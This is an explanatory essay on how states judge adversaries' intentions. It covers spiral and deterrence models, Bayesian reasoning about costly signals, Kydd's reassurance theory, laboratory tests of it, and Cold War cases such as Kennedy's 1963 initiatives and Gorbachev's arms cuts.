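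The best evidence of how governments judge their adversaries comes from archives. For *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews, to find out what officials cited when they judged an adversary's intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union under President Carter and in Reagan's second term. Intelligence agencies relied mostly on the adversary's military capabilities, which they had the staff and expertise to measure. Leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting their counterparts. Carter's advisers disagreed about what the same Soviet actions in Africa meant. Reagan became much more trusting after meeting Gorbachev, while his intelligence agencies still focused on Soviet weapons.

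An arms cut may thus impress the analysts without moving the president, while a good summit may persuade the president but not the analysts. Both groups can be misled. Analysts can learn little about motive from weapons when frightened and greedy states buy the same ones, and Chamberlain's impression of Hitler was as vivid as Reagan's of Gorbachev, but wrong. Yarhi-Milo's cases all come from two democracies, and documents show which evidence officials cited, which may not be the evidence that convinced them. Still, all three cases cast doubt on the idea that governments weigh a rival's costly actions as a neutral observer would.

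### Mistakes that only one side knows about

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that fear can grow even between states that reason perfectly well and without bias. Acemoglu and Wolitzky later asked how long such fear lasts, and found that it depends on whether a state knows when its rival has misread it.

Suppose countries A and B are both security seekers and take turns moving first each year. The first mover either arms or holds back, and the other sees this and responds. Each gets 1 point if both hold back, 0 if both arm, 0.5 if it arms alone and −1 if it holds back alone. Arming is always visible, but restraint has a 5 per cent chance of looking like arming. Each country initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is greedy and will arm every time. If the first mover considers only the current year, it should hold back as long as it puts that chance below about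 47 per cent.

In the first year A holds back, but B thinks it sees A arming. B raises its estimate of the probability that A is greedy from 10 to 69 per cent. B moves first in the second year, and it arms.

If A knows about B's mistake, it knows that even a frightened B would have armed, so it has learned nothing bad about B's aims. A arms that year to protect itself but holds back again in the third. There is a 95 per cent chance that B will see this correctly, and if it does, it will know that A is not greedy, because a greedy state would never have held back. New mistakes may interrupt the peace, but the two countries eventually learn enough about each other for it to last.

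If A doesn't know about the mistake, it sees only that B has armed. B may have misread A in the first year, or A may have just misread B. Even allowing for both possibilities, A's estimate that B is greedy rises to 53 per cent, above the threshold. A therefore arms in the third year, which gives B no reason to revise its view of A, and both arm every year after that. Neither can learn the other's motives from this behaviour, because a frightened state and a greedy one now act the same way.

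Forgetting how a conflict began can help end it. In another version of the model, each country knows only what the other appeared to do on its last turn to go first. The longer the two have dealt with each other, the more chances there have been for an accident to start a conflict, so a conflict becomes weaker evidence of the other side's aims. With the same numbers, the country whose turn it is tries restraint again every three years. If better intelligence cuts the rate of mistakes from 5 per cent to 1, a conflict becomes harder to attribute to an accident, and the countries wait twelve years between attempts. So although mistakes fall by four-fifths, the share of years with conflict falls only from about 10 per cent to 6. Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that reducing mistrust and misperception together is important.

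Misperception also does harm when one side is greedy. In the deterrence game, the attacker would like to attack but not if it expects retaliation, and the defender wants to retaliate against a real attack but not a false alarm. More false alarms make the defender more hesitant, so the attacker can risk attacking more often. With the defender's payoffs as above, the chance of an attack rises from about 2 per cent to 9 per cent when the rate of false alarms rises from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. The defender also retaliates more often, sometimes when the other side has not attacked.

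Arms control can help with both problems. Inspections make mistakes less common, and regular consultation reveals them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where each could privately question the other's compliance with their agreements. When one side asks about a suspicious building, the other learns that it has caused alarm. It can then explain the building and excuse whatever its rival did in response.

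But the recovery in the model depends on B concluding that a state which holds back is not greedy. Dulles would have seen A's restraint clearly, but he would have attributed it to a shortage of money and kept arming.

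## When restraint can change an adversary's mind

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a form of restraint that someone like Dulles would find harder to explain away. He called it GRIT, short for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, and described it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would take a series of small conciliatory steps without waiting for a treaty and invite the other to reciprocate.

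Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the book. A government should announce each step before taking it, present it as part of a deliberate policy, and ask for some kind of reply. The rival should not be able to predict the step. The steps should come from many fields, including science, trade and law as well as arms. The government should take larger risks only as the other side reciprocates, but keep taking steps for a considerable time even without a reply. It also has to be sincere, since Osgood expected both allies and enemies to see through a pretence. He thought GRIT was "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following.

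Osgood gave examples in October 1961 to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard. According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), he suggested that the United States could make its early-warning system work in both directions, which would show that it did not intend to strike first. He also suggested that it could withdraw from some foreign bases.

*Unilateral Initiatives* answers the objection that acting alone is reckless by arguing that the arms race was itself a series of unilateral steps, since no treaty had required either side to build. Osgood also wanted each step to be small and reversible enough to leave American security intact, as the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains. But a greedy state might also be willing to take a step that safe.

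### How much a step should prove

Suppose a security seeker would take a certain step with probability 0.8, and a greedy state would take it with probability 0.2. An observer initially thinks there is a probability p that the rival is a security seeker. After seeing the step, Bayes' rule says that the observer's estimate should be:

0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

The numerator is the chance that the rival is a security seeker and takes the step, and the denominator is the chance that the rival takes the step whether or not it is a security seeker.

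An observer who starts at 50 per cent should move to 80 per cent after one step and to 94 per cent after a second, independent step. An observer who starts at 5 per cent should move to only 17 per cent after one step, 46 after two and 77 after three. The more cautious analyst in the foreign ministry, who wanted to be 75 per cent sure before accepting a full freeze, would need to see one step if he started at 50 per cent and three if he started at 5. Osgood was right to tell governments to persist, because a rival that remains suspicious after the first gesture may be reasoning correctly.

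These figures assume that each step is independent evidence. If a greedy state is faking goodwill, it will probably take the second step as readily as a security seeker would, and the estimate should stay at 80 per cent. The same is true if the rival is short of money and every step saves some. Osgood's rule about spreading steps across many fields helps here, since a shortage of money might explain a smaller army but would not explain a two-way warning system.

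If security seekers and greedy states would take the step equally often, an observer learns nothing from it. Believers in the spiral and deterrence models can also disagree about how often greedy states would take it. Suppose both start with a 50 per cent estimate that the state is a security seeker, and both think a security seeker would take the step with probability 0.8. The believer in the spiral model thinks a greedy state would take it with probability 0.2, and so raises the estimate to 80 per cent. The believer in the deterrence model puts that probability at 0.6, thinking that greedy states often make such gestures to lull their victims. This observer should raise the estimate only to 57 per cent, and would need to see four independent steps of this kind to pass 75 per cent. The same observer would learn more from a refusal, which should lower the estimate to 33 per cent.

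In the earlier illustration of hawks and doves, one signal moved the doves from 60 per cent to 75 and the hawks from 30 to 32. These figures imply that the doves thought a security seeker twice as likely as a greedy state to send the signal, and the hawks only about 1.1 times as likely. Different starting points cannot explain why the hawks moved less. If both groups had thought a security seeker four times as likely to send the signal, the hawks would have moved further than the doves, from 30 per cent to 63. The hawks may have been biased, or they may have had good reason to think that greedy states send such signals too. Finding out would require working out what a greedy state would give up by sending the signal.

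### Why arming can frighten an unbiased observer

Kydd's finding that fear can grow without bias comes from *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), which applies this kind of reasoning to military build-ups. In his model, a state is uncertain about both its rival's aims and how frightened the rival is. Greedy states and fearful security seekers build arms, while security seekers that trust the other side do not.

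Suppose a country thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, a 20 per cent chance that it is a frightened security seeker, and a 60 per cent chance that it is a trusting one. The rival then builds weapons, which a trusting security seeker would not do. If the country reasons correctly, it now thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival is greedy, more than double its earlier estimate.

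The size of the increase depends on how many security seekers the country thinks are afraid of it. If it thought that all of them were, its estimate would stay at 20 per cent after the rival built. If it thought that none of them were, building would prove that the rival was greedy. Acheson and Connally reasoned this way about the Atlantic treaty. They were wrong to leave out the frightened security seeker, but in Kydd's model including it reduces the alarm without removing it.

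By the same reasoning, a trusting security seeker reveals its motives by not building weapons, so hostility can spiral downwards as well as upwards. Restraint is harder for a fearful security seeker, because it must accept some danger to reassure its rival. Kydd found that weak states, and states that would suffer especially badly from arms races and wars, are the most likely to hold back to signal good intentions.

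### Choosing the size of the first step

Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy states can reassure each other with such a signal if they are willing to take more risk for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Both kinds of state suffer if they hold back and the other side takes advantage. But an untrustworthy state also gives up the chance to take advantage itself, so it loses more by holding back.

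Kydd's model has two rounds, a first step and then a main issue. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with payoffs equivalent to these:

| | Both hold back | It arms alone | Both arm | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy state | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

These are the payoffs on the main issue. The first step has the same payoffs multiplied by α, the step's importance relative to the main issue. Each state initially assigns probability t to the other being a security seeker. If the main issue were the only one, a security seeker should hold back only if t is above one half.

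Suppose that t is one third and that each state will trust the other on the main issue only if the other holds back in the first round. A greedy state that fakes restraint loses α points in the first round, whatever its rival does. In return, it has a one in three chance of fooling a security seeker on the main issue and getting 3 points instead of 1. That chance adds two-thirds of a point on average, so the greedy state will fake restraint if α is below two-thirds.

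A security seeker also takes a risk by holding back. It gains α points if the rival is a security seeker and loses α if the rival is greedy, for an expected loss of α/3. But it has a one in three chance of winning the rival's trust, and that chance is again worth two-thirds of a point. It will therefore hold back if α is below 2. When α is between two-thirds and 2, only security seekers hold back, so a single move reveals which type a state is.

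In general, α must be at least 2t to discourage greedy states from restraint. If t is below one half, α must also be at most 2t/(1 − 2t), or security seekers will not risk restraint.

| Initial chance that the rival is a security seeker | Smallest step that greedy states will not fake | Largest step that security seekers will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 67% of the main issue | 200% |
| 20% | 40% | 67% |
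| 5% | 10% | 11% |

Some suitable step exists at every level of trust above zero. Kydd concluded in a 2005 book that security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But when trust is at 5 per cent, the first step must be worth between 10 and 11 per cent of the main issue, and no government can measure a missile base's importance that precisely. Osgood's small, safe steps are about the right size for deeply suspicious rivals, but steps that are slightly too small prove little.

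### Testing the model in a laboratory

Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, for 18 sessions at Purdue University. The computer paired them at random and made each player either "benign", with a security seeker's payoffs, or "hostile", with a greedy state's. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. Each point on the main issue was worth about 33 cents. The first round ranged from a fifth as important as the second to twice as important. After seeing what their partner did in the first round, players guessed the partner's type, earning 50 cents if they were right, and then played the second round.

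The signals worked as Kydd had predicted. When the first round mattered least, benign players sent less than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, and when it mattered most they sent nearly 85 per cent. Players also trusted cooperative signals more when the first round mattered more, but benign players were then less willing to send them. As a result, pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first had been moderately important.

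But they cooperated much less than the model predicted. It predicted that two benign players would always cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Averaged over the three levels of trust, they did so just over 40 per cent of the time at the stakes that produced the most cooperation. With high initial trust, the highest rate was 54 per cent. With low initial trust, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time even at intermediate stakes, so trust mattered far more than Kydd had suggested.

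Benign players refused to cooperate in the first round about 43 per cent of the time when cooperating would have earned them more on average. With high trust and a first round six-tenths as important as the second, for example, a benign player could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating in that round and 65 cents by refusing. The players who refused were also worse judges of their partners. When a partner cooperated, their trust rose by 19 percentage points, compared with 25 for players who had cooperated themselves, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is a trait of some people and not a rational response to uncertainty.

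Students playing for less than a dollar a round are a poor guide to how often governments would cooperate. Yoder and Haynes accept that officials may reason better than their players did, in which case the model's predictions could be more accurate outside the laboratory. But the players also had an easier task than any government, because they knew the exact payoffs and the exact odds that their partner was benign. Governments have to guess at both, and a mistake may lead to war. However, they have more than two rounds in which to build trust.

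### Whether any signal is safe enough to send

Offensive realists think that great powers can almost never trust one another and so have to compete. They argue that Kydd's suitable step seldom exists in practice, because a step that a greedy state would not copy is usually too dangerous for a frightened state to take.

In *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers seldom make significant arms cuts, because cuts may leave them vulnerable and suggest a lack of resolve. They also cannot signal peaceful intentions by buying only defensive weapons, because their many different missions require offensive ones too. Even if a state could be sure of its rival's present intentions, new leaders or a change in the balance of power might alter them. The United States, for instance, could learn little from Japan's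 restraint in 1922 about what Japan would want in 1941.

Rosato is right that governments cannot be certain of a rival's intentions, but they do not need to be. In the foreign ministry example, the smaller step was worthwhile if there was more than a one-in-three chance that the rival was a security seeker. A signal that raises a government's estimate of that chance from 25 to 40 per cent leaves it deeply unsure of its rival but still changes what it should do.

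Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, give the offensive realists a more surprising argument. In their model, two states can fail to cooperate even when each is certain that the other is trustworthy. The failure starts from small differences in how they judge the offense-defense balance. Each state estimates the defender's advantage on a scale where negative values mean that the attacker has the advantage, and each thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be lower than its own as higher.

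A state whose estimate is far enough below zero will arm whatever its rival does. A state with a slightly higher estimate thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower and that the rival will therefore arm. If being caught unarmed would be bad enough, it will arm too. A state with an estimate slightly higher still then faces the same problem, and so on all the way up the scale. Two states may both be certain that defence has the advantage and that each would prefer mutual restraint, yet both arm because each is unsure what the other thinks it believes.

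Few governments reason through that many layers, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deeper fears. They also found that in many situations talking beforehand does not help. But the states in their model can only talk, so, as Yoder and Haynes point out, the model does not refute Kydd's argument. His states reassure each other through actions that would require a greedy state to give something up.

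A more practical difficulty is that such actions often hurt a security seeker too. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, observes that a state which cuts its army to reassure one rival becomes weaker against every other. Threats do less harm to a sincere state. A state that publicly vows to defend a province loses nothing by the vow if it means to keep it, and any extra troops it sends will be useful if war comes. A state that sincerely wants peace therefore has more reason not to signal its intentions than one that is willing to fight.

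Yoder argues that signing a treaty credibly signals a state's good intentions only if the terms favour the other side, because a greedy state would also sign a treaty that left it relatively stronger. Cautious governments, however, usually insist on even terms. A treaty with even terms can still reduce fear, but it gives neither side much reason to change its mind about what the other wants.

Domestic policy may offer a safer signal. In *The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, Roseanne McManus and her coauthors argue that a government's choices at home can reveal something about its intentions abroad without leaving it open to exploitation, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*. For example, a government can free political prisoners without giving up any missiles. But the rival has to believe that how a government treats its own people is related to its foreign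 aims. Rosato doubts that such inferences are safe, noting that Germany fought four other great powers in the First World War, and he counts all five as liberal.

### When the rival is growing stronger

A state that is gaining power has a particular reason to look harmless. Suppose a rising greedy state could grab something worth 2 points now. Its rivals would then try to contain it, and it could expect only 3 more points later. If it behaved well and they left it alone, it could expect 10 points later. Until it is strong, it will therefore behave as well as a security seeker would.

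An observer who understands this should learn little from a rising state's restraint. If a security seeker would take a step with probability 0.8 and a rising greedy state would take it with probability 0.7, seeing the step raises the observer's estimate that the state is a security seeker from 50 per cent to only 53. Five independent steps would raise it to 66. Even a sincere state cannot easily prove its sincerity while it is still weak. Yoder thinks China faced this problem in the early 2000s, when it had shown little sign of wanting to revise the international order. Americans knew that a China with larger ambitions would have behaved in much the same way, and Washington hedged.

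Kydd's 1997 finding that weak states are especially likely to signal by holding back is also somewhat less reassuring for this reason. A weak state's restraint may be a fair guide to its future behaviour if it will stay weak. But if it is growing quickly, its rivals most want to know what it will do once its present constraints are gone, and they can learn little about that from its restraint while those constraints remain.

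Misbehaviour by a rising state can be misleading too. In the late nineteenth century the United States had several disputes with Britain in the Western Hemisphere, over issues that mattered far more to the Americans than to the British. As American power grew, these disputes were settled in its favour, and the two countries turned out to have largely compatible aims on the wider questions Britain cared about most. A British official who treated the quarrels as proof of general hostility would have been wrong. But greedy states exploit the same ambiguity. Germany claimed in the 1930s that it wanted only to reunite ethnic Germans, which made its demands look limited.

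Yoder describes two partial remedies. The first is for the established power to contain the rising state to a limited degree, however the rising state behaves. Suppose this reduces the reward for good behaviour in the example above from 10 points to 4. A greedy state now does better to grab what it can, for a total of 5, so a state that keeps holding back is more likely to be sincere. But a sincere state is contained too, which may frighten it into the arms race the policy was meant to avoid.

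The established power can instead withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there. A greedy state has less reason to pretend when it faces fewer constraints, so continued restraint would be stronger evidence that it isn't greedy. But if the rising state turns out to be greedy, the established power will have given up its position in the region to find that out.

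## How each model reads the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union each tried both arming and restraint during the Cold War, so believers in either model can find episodes that support it. They have argued most about the missile build-ups of the 1960s and 1970s, a short thaw in 1963, and Mikhail Gorbachev's military cuts in the late 1980s.

### Did Soviet and American arms respond to each other?

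People who apply the spiral model to weapons programmes often call it the "action-reaction" thesis. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, was its best-known advocate. On this account, American planners did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, so they assumed a large number and built to match it. Soviet planners then saw a real American build-up and responded with their own. The writer quoted in *Unilateral Initiatives* thought that the United States armed whenever it even suspected the Soviet Union of arming. If the thesis is right, restraint by one side should lead the other to hold back too.

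The strategist Albert Wohlstetter disputed the first step of this account in a 1974 article, *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He compared American forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most had been too low. American spending on strategic forces had also fallen. Exaggerated fears could therefore hardly have been driving American purchases in those years. But they had done so a little earlier. In the late 1950s many Americans believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on it, sped up the American missile programmes when he took office.

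Soviet behavior looks worse for the thesis. A retired army engineer recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and 40 missile submarines, while the Soviet Union went on to 1,600 and 62. Harold Brown told a congressional committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had not responded to American restraint, and that the Soviets built whether or not the Americans did. Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, found no evidence that other countries had answered American restraint with their own.

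But a frightened country that was far behind would also keep building after its rival stopped. In Richardson's equations, a country reacts to the size of its rival's arsenal, not to how fast that arsenal is growing. The Soviet equation is dy/dt = lx − by + h, where x is the number of American missiles and y is the number of Soviet missiles. Suppose x stays at 1,000 and b = 0.3. If the Soviet Union reacted only to American missiles (l = 0.48, h = 0), its force would level off at 1,600. If it ignored American missiles and built for reasons of its own (l = 0, h = 480), its force would follow exactly the same path. Once the American number stopped changing, an observer could no longer tell from Soviet numbers which of these was happening.

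A remark by the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov supports the idea of a delayed reaction. After the Cuban missile crisis, in which the Soviet Union backed down while far behind in missiles, he told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. The remark could reflect fear or a desire to win the next confrontation.

Some of the evidence that Trachtenberg and his colleagues collected also suggests that the Soviets reacted to the United States as the deterrence model predicts. Richard Perle told them that when McNamara fixed the number of American missile silos, he encouraged Soviet planners to build enough missiles to destroy every silo. Trachtenberg and his colleagues also argue that the United States halted the build-up of Soviet medium-range missiles by putting its own in Europe. If both claims are true, the Soviet Union built more missiles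 when the United States limited its own and fewer when the United States deployed more. Brown's remark instead implies that American choices made no difference.

A third possibility is that much of the build-up had little to do with fear or ambition. A 1995 study for the Pentagon, which Trachtenberg and colleagues quote, found that the Soviets did respond to American advances in technology, but it attributed the number of Soviet weapons mainly to a huge defence industry that needed steady production. An official 1981 Pentagon history found "complex patterns of mutual influence" and rejected sweeping claims about action-reaction cycles. Trachtenberg and colleagues use this history against the spiral model, but the same passage also rejects sweeping claims about "inexorable Soviet designs", on which a simple version of the deterrence model would depend.

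The spiral model does somewhat better on the question of whether arms caused hostility, as well as more arms. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), on the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, describes an American fear that Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American ones in their silos from the early 1980s. Some Americans expected Moscow to use this advantage to expand its influence, even though an attack would have been a wild gamble. They were predicting Soviet political behaviour partly from Soviet weapons. The political scientists Lebow and Stein describe a similar mistake, in which American strategists read professional discussions in a Soviet military journal as proof of offensive intentions.

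### The Kennedy experiment

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union. He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called the months that followed "the Kennedy experiment", and they are the closest there has been to a real trial of Osgood's GRIT. The table lists the main exchanges, including some from 1964.

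| Date | American step | Soviet step |
|---|---|---|
| June 1963 | Stops atmospheric tests | Stops its own tests and says it will end production of strategic bombers |
| June 1963 | Drops its objection to full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN | Drops its objection to UN observers in Yemen |
| June 1963 | Agrees to a hotline between the two governments | Agrees to the hotline |
| August 1963 | Signs the Limited Test Ban Treaty | Signs the treaty |
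| October 1963 | Approves wheat sales to the Soviet Union; supports a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit | Supports the resolution |
| Late 1963 and 1964 | Announces cuts in military spending and in production of material for nuclear weapons | Announces similar cuts |

A believer in the spiral model can point to the speed of the replies. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced the end of bomber production five days after the speech, though no agreement required him to. The Americans also seem to have lost interest first. Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, wrote that the Soviets began to offer initiatives of their own, which put Washington "on the spot". The administration thought that hopes in the West were rising too fast, West Germany was objecting, and an election was approaching. If the Americans did lose interest first, the experiment ended before anyone found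 out how far the Soviet Union would have gone.

A supporter of the deterrence model can reply that neither side gave up much. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962, and missiles were already making bombers less important. By Kydd's reasoning, a greedy state could have taken all of these steps at little sacrifice, so an observer should have learned little from them. The Soviet Union also kept building missiles throughout the thaw and for years afterwards. On this reading, Khrushchev became more accommodating because Kennedy had stood firm over Cuba the previous October, and the speech only gave him a dignified way to show it.

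The crisis had changed a good deal. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests for good. An essay in The New York Review of Books doubts that public fear of fallout alone could have produced the treaty, and gives more weight to the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's desperate need to escape the cost of the arms race. Negotiators had also been working on a test ban for years. According to the Hoover Institution, Eisenhower had pursued one since 1958, and Kennedy decided within three months of taking office to continue the effort.

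CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) includes failed attempts at restraint as well as successful ones. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other photograph its territory from the air, but Moscow rejected the idea within weeks. In 1958 the two sides stopped testing after rushing through many final tests, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. A halt to testing led to a treaty in 1963 but not in 1958, which suggests that circumstances mattered more than the halt itself. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides stopped together in 1958, whereas Kennedy acted first in 1963.

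The Cuban missile crisis cannot explain everything, though. Soviet propaganda on disarmament hardened again between March and May 1963, well after the crisis, and softened from June. That timing suggests Kennedy's speech had an effect, but Khrushchev had agreed to high-level talks in Moscow before the speech, and Kennedy used it to announce them. Kennedy's team had also consulted the Soviets informally beforehand, according to Russia Matters, a website on American–Russian relations. The speech probably sped up the agreements and warmed the mood, but both governments were already moving towards a test ban.

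Kennedy may not have been conducting an experiment at all. According to the Belfer Center article, he knew Osgood's book. But McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, recalled that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Bundy also said that he had not heard of GRIT himself until decades later. If Bundy was right, the later American steps were improvised replies to events, which makes it harder to say which side was leading.

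### Gorbachev's cuts

Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave up much more than Kennedy or Khrushchev had. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control* lists his main steps. He stopped underground nuclear tests from 1985 to 1987 and let American scientists put instruments near the Soviet test sites. In 1987 he signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles under which the Soviet Union gave up more warheads than the United States did. That year he also let Americans visit the disputed radar at Krasnoyarsk. In December 1988 he promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men, 10,000 tanks and 800 aircraft without asking for anything in return. He also withdrew from Afghanistan.

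In his 2000 article, Kydd applied his theory of reassurance to these policies and interpreted them as costly signals. The December 1988 cuts fit the theory best. They included tank divisions stationed in Eastern Europe and units trained to cross rivers under fire, which a state would need far more to invade Western Europe than to defend itself.

Suppose an American official initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet Union was a security seeker. If 80 per cent of security seekers and 60 per cent of greedy states would stop testing, the halt in tests should have raised the estimate only to 25 per cent. If 50 per cent of security seekers and 5 per cent of greedy states would make the 1988 cuts, those cuts should have raised it from there to 77 per cent.

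A believer in the deterrence model would dispute the 0.05. The Soviet economy was failing, and the United States had spent most of the decade building up its forces. A greedy state in that position might have cut its army to recover its strength. If the right figure was 0.25, the official's estimate should have reached only 40 per cent. Khrushchev's announced cut of 1.2 million men in 1956 was more than twice as large as Gorbachev's but led to no lasting détente, so the size of a cut cannot explain why people are persuaded.

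Jervis gave most of the credit to changes inside the Soviet Union. He observed in 1991 that the enormous obstacles to arms control under Leonid Brezhnev had disappeared under Gorbachev. Arms controllers had long dismissed the idea that a government that represses its own people is more likely to be aggressive abroad, but Jervis thought events now gave it a good deal of support, because progress on arms control coincided with liberalisation at home.

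Jervis explains why the Soviet government wanted to cut its forces, and Kydd explains how foreigners came to trust it, so both can be right. American officials could not observe Gorbachev's aims directly. In early 1989 the new administration of George H. W. Bush paused to review its policy, and Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western allies. These doubts became harder to maintain as Soviet troops went home and Moscow let communist governments in Eastern Europe fall.

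Détente requires hostility to fall on both sides, and it may have fallen for different reasons on each. Soviet hostility seems to have fallen largely because Soviet politics changed, while American hostility fell partly because Soviet restraint made that change believable. If Gorbachev had changed his aims but kept his tank divisions in place, Washington might well have kept up the pressure, and Gorbachev's hard-line opponents could have said that conciliation had failed. If so, Soviet restraint was a cause of détente, though it did not start the process.

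One of the changes inside the Soviet Union was in its thinking about arms. Jervis writes in his 2001 article that the Soviet Union had made itself less safe by keeping an army in Europe that was too large and built to attack. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States developed more nuclear options in response. Gorbachev realised that a defensive posture would reassure them, and so in effect accepted much of the spiral model's account of the Soviet army.

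### Was the Cold War a security dilemma?

In that 2001 article, Jervis asks whether the Cold War as a whole was a security dilemma. If it was, he reasons, each side should have been preoccupied with defending what it had, regretted the conflict, and welcomed ways to reduce it. Disputes should have gone unsettled mainly because each side feared that the other would exploit its concessions. He finds some of this in the record, but concludes that "the root of the conflict at best was a clash of social systems".

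His case rests largely on what Soviet leaders wanted. Joseph Stalin looked for openings in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and held back mainly where he expected strong resistance. He also needed foreign enemies to justify his absolute power at home, so a friendlier world would have been a problem for him. Later leaders were less suspicious but still believed that history was moving towards communism and that they had a duty to help. In Vienna in 1961, Kennedy asked Khrushchev for a contest of ideas that would not threaten either country's vital interests. Khrushchev replied that nobody could confine an idea to the countries that had already adopted it. The Soviet government did not expect the status quo to last, so it saw little value in an offer to respect it.

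The United States, by contrast, would have been glad to keep things as they were. But its leaders did not think this was possible and feared that one country's fall to communism would lead to others, so they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis writes that "it was fear that motivated the United States to seek gains". He calls the result a "deep" security dilemma, in which each side might give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement would make both feel safe. Correcting misperceptions does not solve this kind of problem.

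Jervis sees a more ordinary security dilemma in two areas. One is Europe, where the outlines of a settlement acceptable to both sides were visible by the early 1950s but took almost a quarter of a century to formalise. The other is the nuclear competition from the mid-1960s, when the Soviet Union became able to retaliate after any American attack. Jervis thinks leaders on both sides then feared falling behind more than they hoped to gain from being ahead, and that buying weapons "generated conflict rather than merely reflecting it". In terms of the equation g = G + cy, he thinks c was above zero, but G, the part of the grievance unrelated to arms, was large. Arms control could have made the Cold War milder and cheaper without ending it.

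Which model fits can also depend on how far back one traces a government's reasons. The Cuban missile crisis looks at first like a case of mutual fear, but more recent scholarship suggests that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in Berlin, an offensive motive. He probably cared about Berlin, though, because he wanted to prop up East Germany and keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which are largely defensive aims. A historian who stops at the pressure on Berlin will choose the deterrence model, while one who also considers why Berlin mattered to Khrushchev may choose the spiral model.

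### Why these cases settle so little

Leaders do not try restraint at random. Kennedy tried it after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Gorbachev tried it while he was changing much else. Suppose leaders try restraint in 100 rivalries, 80 of which are already improving, and do not try it in another 100, of which only 20 are improving. Suppose also that restraint has no effect, and that détente follows in 90 per cent of the improving rivalries and 20 per cent of the others. Détente would then follow in 76 of the rivalries where leaders tried restraint and 34 of those where they did not. A historian who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that restraint more than doubled the chance of détente.

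Claims about firmness have the same problem. A nuclear power that stops short of a confrontation may never have intended to go further, but *Deterrence and the Arms Race* observes that people can hardly resist saying that fear of retaliation stopped it.

Each model can also explain any result in hindsight. If relations improve after restraint, a believer in the spiral model says that the restraint calmed the rival's fear, while a believer in the deterrence model says that the rival had run out of money or had already changed its aims. If relations stay bad, the spiral believer says that the restraint was too small or came too late, and the deterrence believer says that the rival was greedy all along. Both may be sincere, but neither can prove the other wrong without knowing the rival's aims.

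Archives can help if historians decide beforehand what each model leads them to expect:

| Question for the archives | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did officials approve new weapons? | They feared attack or coercion. | They wanted to take something or force concessions. |
| How did they privately read the other side's restraint? | They became less afraid and considered cuts of their own. | They saw weakness and raised their demands. |
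| What would they have settled for? | A reliable guarantee of what they already had. | Nothing short of a change in the status quo. |
| When did their aims soften? | After the other side's restraint, and partly because of it. | Before any restraint, or only after firm resistance. |

If Soviet papers showed that Khrushchev had decided to stop making bombers in April 1963, his announcement in June would not really have been a reply to Kennedy. If they showed that Soviet planners had settled on about 1,600 missiles before McNamara fixed the American number, Perle's claim that the American limit encouraged them would be much weaker. For Gorbachev's cuts, American papers would be the most useful, since Kydd's account holds only if American officials revised their view of Soviet aims because of the cuts and not only because of his domestic reforms.

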